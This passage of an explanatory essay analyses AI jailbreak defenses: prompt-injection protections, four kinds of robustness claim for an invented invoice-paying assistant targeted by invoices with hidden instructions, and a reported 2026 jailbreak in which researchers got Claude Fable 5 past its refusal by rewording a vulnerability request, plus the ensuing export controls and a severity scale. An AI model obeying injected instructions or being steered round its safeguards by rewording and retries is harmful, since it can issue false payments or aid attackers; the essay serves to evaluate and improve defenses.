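CaMeL's policies also apply to one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before the agent takes any action, so the system can reject or repair an unsafe plan.

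The user is trusted in all of these designs, which protect against instructions from someone else. They don't help when the user is the attacker and wants a harmful answer, because taking away a tool wouldn't stop the model from giving that answer.

### Four kinds of claim

A developer can't honestly promise a negligible chance of failure for a system that depends on refusals, but can make more limited claims. The table gives four such claims for an invented assistant that reads and pays a company's invoices. The attacker sends invoices with hidden instructions to try to make it issue a false payment.

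| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional certificate | If each altered copy of a malicious invoice has an independent 80% chance of setting off the detector, a majority vote among 51 copies misses the attack less than once in a million times. | A proof, and tests of whether the 80% holds for new attacks |
| Bound for a stated budget | An attacker as skilled as our testers, with 200 attempts, can get a false payment from at most 5% of customers' systems. | Adaptive attacks on 59 randomly chosen systems, with 200 attempts at each and no success |
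| Minimum cost to the attacker | At least three-quarters of attackers as skilled as our testers would need more than 300 hours to get a false payment. | Eleven representative testers who each work for 300 hours without success |
| Bound on damage | Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the assistant can pay only approved suppliers, and no more than $500 a day. | Review and testing, or ideally a proof, of the software that makes payments |

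The certificate is the only one of the four that gives a tiny failure probability, but it depends on a condition that fails if an attacker finds an invoice that gets past most of the copies. A customer should therefore ask how the developer knows that the condition holds, and whether anyone has tried to find such an invoice.

The bound for a stated budget comes from direct measurement, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how attacks work. The numbers 59 and 11 in the table are the smallest that support the second and third claims with 95% confidence if no attack succeeds. Lowering the limit in the second claim from 5% to 1% would take 299 systems, or 59,800 attempts. The result goes out of date when attackers improve, as happened with Opus 5, so such a claim should include a date and a description of the attacker.

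A minimum cost can deter an attacker who has little to gain. If skilled work costs $100 an hour, 300 hours come to $30,000, which isn't worth spending to steal $500. It may be worth spending if the same fake invoice works on 1,000 companies. The minimum cost also applies only to the first attacker to find a method, because anyone can copy the method once it is public. The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues addresses this by continuing to measure, after release, how many hours testers need to find a method.

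The bound on damage assumes that the attack succeeds, so it doesn't depend on how often the model refuses, and extra attempts or better wordings don't weaken it. But it does depend on the developer having thought of every kind of damage. A $500 limit doesn't stop the assistant from paying an approved supplier twice, or from revealing a secret in a payment reference. The limit also applies to each company separately, so if one message works on 1,000 companies at once, the total loss could reach $500,000 a day.

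For the invoice assistant, the developer should start with the damage limit and use the other claims to estimate how often an attack will reach it. This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot that might reveal how to make a weapon. Bans and rate limits can reduce the number of harmful answers, but a single answer may be enough to cause harm, and there is no payment software to limit the damage. The developer then has to rely mainly on measured budgets and costs, and repeat the tests as attackers improve.

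## What happened when the US government acted on a jailbreak of Fable 5?

Governments also have to decide how much failure to accept from a safeguard. The US government faced that question in June 2026, when it placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning of a reported jailbreak. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls on an AI model.

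### From launch to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted partners who use it to defend software.

At launch, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red teams had not found one either, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. But Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

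Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards had stopped it from looking for. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the issue with US officials (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*).

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

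On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures from those tests, and it doesn't say who measured the 99% or how.

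### The government's reasons

In his June 30 announcement, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the two models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

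Kessler cited CAISI's assessments, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers also thought highly of the original safeguards. These accounts are compatible, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that a government won't accept. But without CAISI's results, outsiders can't tell how large CAISI thought the risk was.

In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and what would get the restriction lifted.

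The legal basis was doubtful too. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether sending a prompt to a model and reading the answer counts as an export, because the user never receives the model itself.

### How serious was the bypass?

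Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. It refused to review the code for security issues, but fixed the code when they asked for that instead. In several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test the fixes.

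Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company argues that none of this was dangerous, because weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself would give them little. Known and planted vulnerabilities let researchers check the answers, but they may also be fairly easy to find. It matters more for security whether the same wording would get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that no other model can. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but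 the comparison doesn't show what would happen on harder code.

The administration took the finding more seriously. CNAS reports that the administration described it as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

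### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Moussouris says Fable 5 was doing legitimate work, because defenders need a model that can fix the flaws in a file, explain why they matter and write tests for the fixes. Removing that ability would make the model worse at defence. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter calling for the controls to be lifted, though most had not seen the paper.

The researchers' method was arguably a jailbreak. If their request was to find the vulnerabilities, they failed with one wording and succeeded with another, which is how many jailbreaks work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

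In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list classifies fixing simple or known vulnerabilities as benign. It classifies finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, although the classifiers block much of this work as a safety margin. It classifies developing exploits as high-risk, and Anthropic wants to block it.

By that list, most of what the Amazon researchers got was work Anthropic had blocked only as a precaution. The exploit is harder to classify, because a script that checks a fix often has to trigger the original flaw, and the same code can serve as a defender's test or the start of an attack.

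### Can a government ask for no jailbreaks?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, objected to recalling a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

Other models have been jailbroken too. In April 2026, according to CNAS, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A government can demand a model with no jailbreaks, but at present a developer could probably comply only by not releasing the model to the public.

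It isn't clear that the US government demanded this. Lutnick's letter gave no standard, so Anthropic had to infer one. The terms for lifting the controls were about the company's conduct. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

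Anthropic can keep promises like these even if some jailbreaks succeed, but the promises don't limit how often that happens. A government that wanted a limit could ask for a maximum success rate at a stated attack budget, or a minimum cost to the attacker for a successful jailbreak.

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the severity. Testing variants would show whether a fix works only on the reported wording, and testing other models would show how much more an attacker gains from the jailbroken model than from the others.

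### "No universal jailbreak found"

This claim doesn't rule out narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic said at the time that it expected some, so the Amazon finding didn't contradict the claim. But an attacker with a single goal needs only a narrow jailbreak that works for that goal.

The claim also depends on how much testing was done. If every hour of testing has the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, then by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one gives 95% confidence that similar testers would need more than about 333 hours on average to find one. Forty-two people could do that much testing in one eight-hour day, and Fable 5 had far more users than that.

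Skill matters as well as time. CNAS, citing Fable 5's model card, says the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic did not count this jailbreak as universal, but the speed of the work suggests that 1,000 hours of bug hunting is a poor guide to what a specialist team can do.

Hours are also a poor measure of the number of attempts. In tests of an earlier Anthropic defence, people made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours, or roughly 116 an hour. At that pace, 1,000 hours would allow about 116,000 attempts. A program making one attempt a second would make as many in about 32 hours, unless Anthropic banned it first.

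### "Over 99% blocked"

The 99% figure covers one technique, which the new classifier was trained to recognise. It doesn't measure how well the classifier stops other techniques, or an attacker who studies what it blocks and changes the wording until something passes. Gray Swan's results with a stronger attacker show that such differences can matter a lot.

Even for the reported technique, the figure doesn't show whether retrying would work. That depends on whether every attempt has a small chance of getting through or only attempts on a few pieces of code do. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much they varied. It says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

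A block doesn't always leave an attacker without an answer, because blocked requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. For the code in the Amazon paper, a blocked user might therefore get much the same help from the older model. This fits Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't.

The classifier also hinders defenders, because it now flags routine coding and debugging more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that this is the daily work of defence. Most organisations that do this work will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic acknowledged the increase in false alarms in its announcement but didn't give its size, so readers can't weigh it against the 99%.

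### A scale for severity

The trouble in June arose partly because the company and the government had no shared way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak technique on four axes. The table combines the draft with an outline Anthropic published on June 30.

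| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is expert-level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
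| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been rated serious, but the same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

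By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also rate CJS-0, since weaker models could match its results. An official who believed it would work on harder code would score it higher. Settling that dispute with the scale would require testing the technique on harder code.

Reliability has no axis of its own and mainly affects the score for capability gain, which is lower if a technique produces many bad answers and only an expert can pick out the good ones. This condition makes sense because failures matter less to an attacker who can check answers automatically. The June outline also gave a lower ease score to techniques that need many retries, but ease measures human effort, and a script can make a thousand attempts with hardly any.

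An unreliable jailbreak can still get a high rating because of a single output. For example, assessors can raise the rating of a jailbreak that works once in 10,000 attempts solely because it reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

CNAS proposed a different set of axes a few days earlier. One of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in an agent's long tasks. Neither proposal sets an attack budget, so one assessor could try a technique ten times, another could try it 10,000 times, and they could reach different ratings.

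It is unclear whether any other company has adopted Anthropic's scale. Anthropic itself may be using it, since its September system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", a term that matches the name of the scale's top level.

### The pause in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company's stated reason was that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

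This is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

In June, Anthropic had argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a model. The pause doesn't contradict that, because a more capable model can give an attacker more help each time its safeguards fail. A failure rate that was acceptable for Fable 5 may therefore be too high for its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them very small.

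Amodei's explanation of the pause doesn't include a failure rate that the classifiers have to meet or an attack budget they have to withstand. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far short the classifiers fell, or check whether they meet the standard when releases resume.
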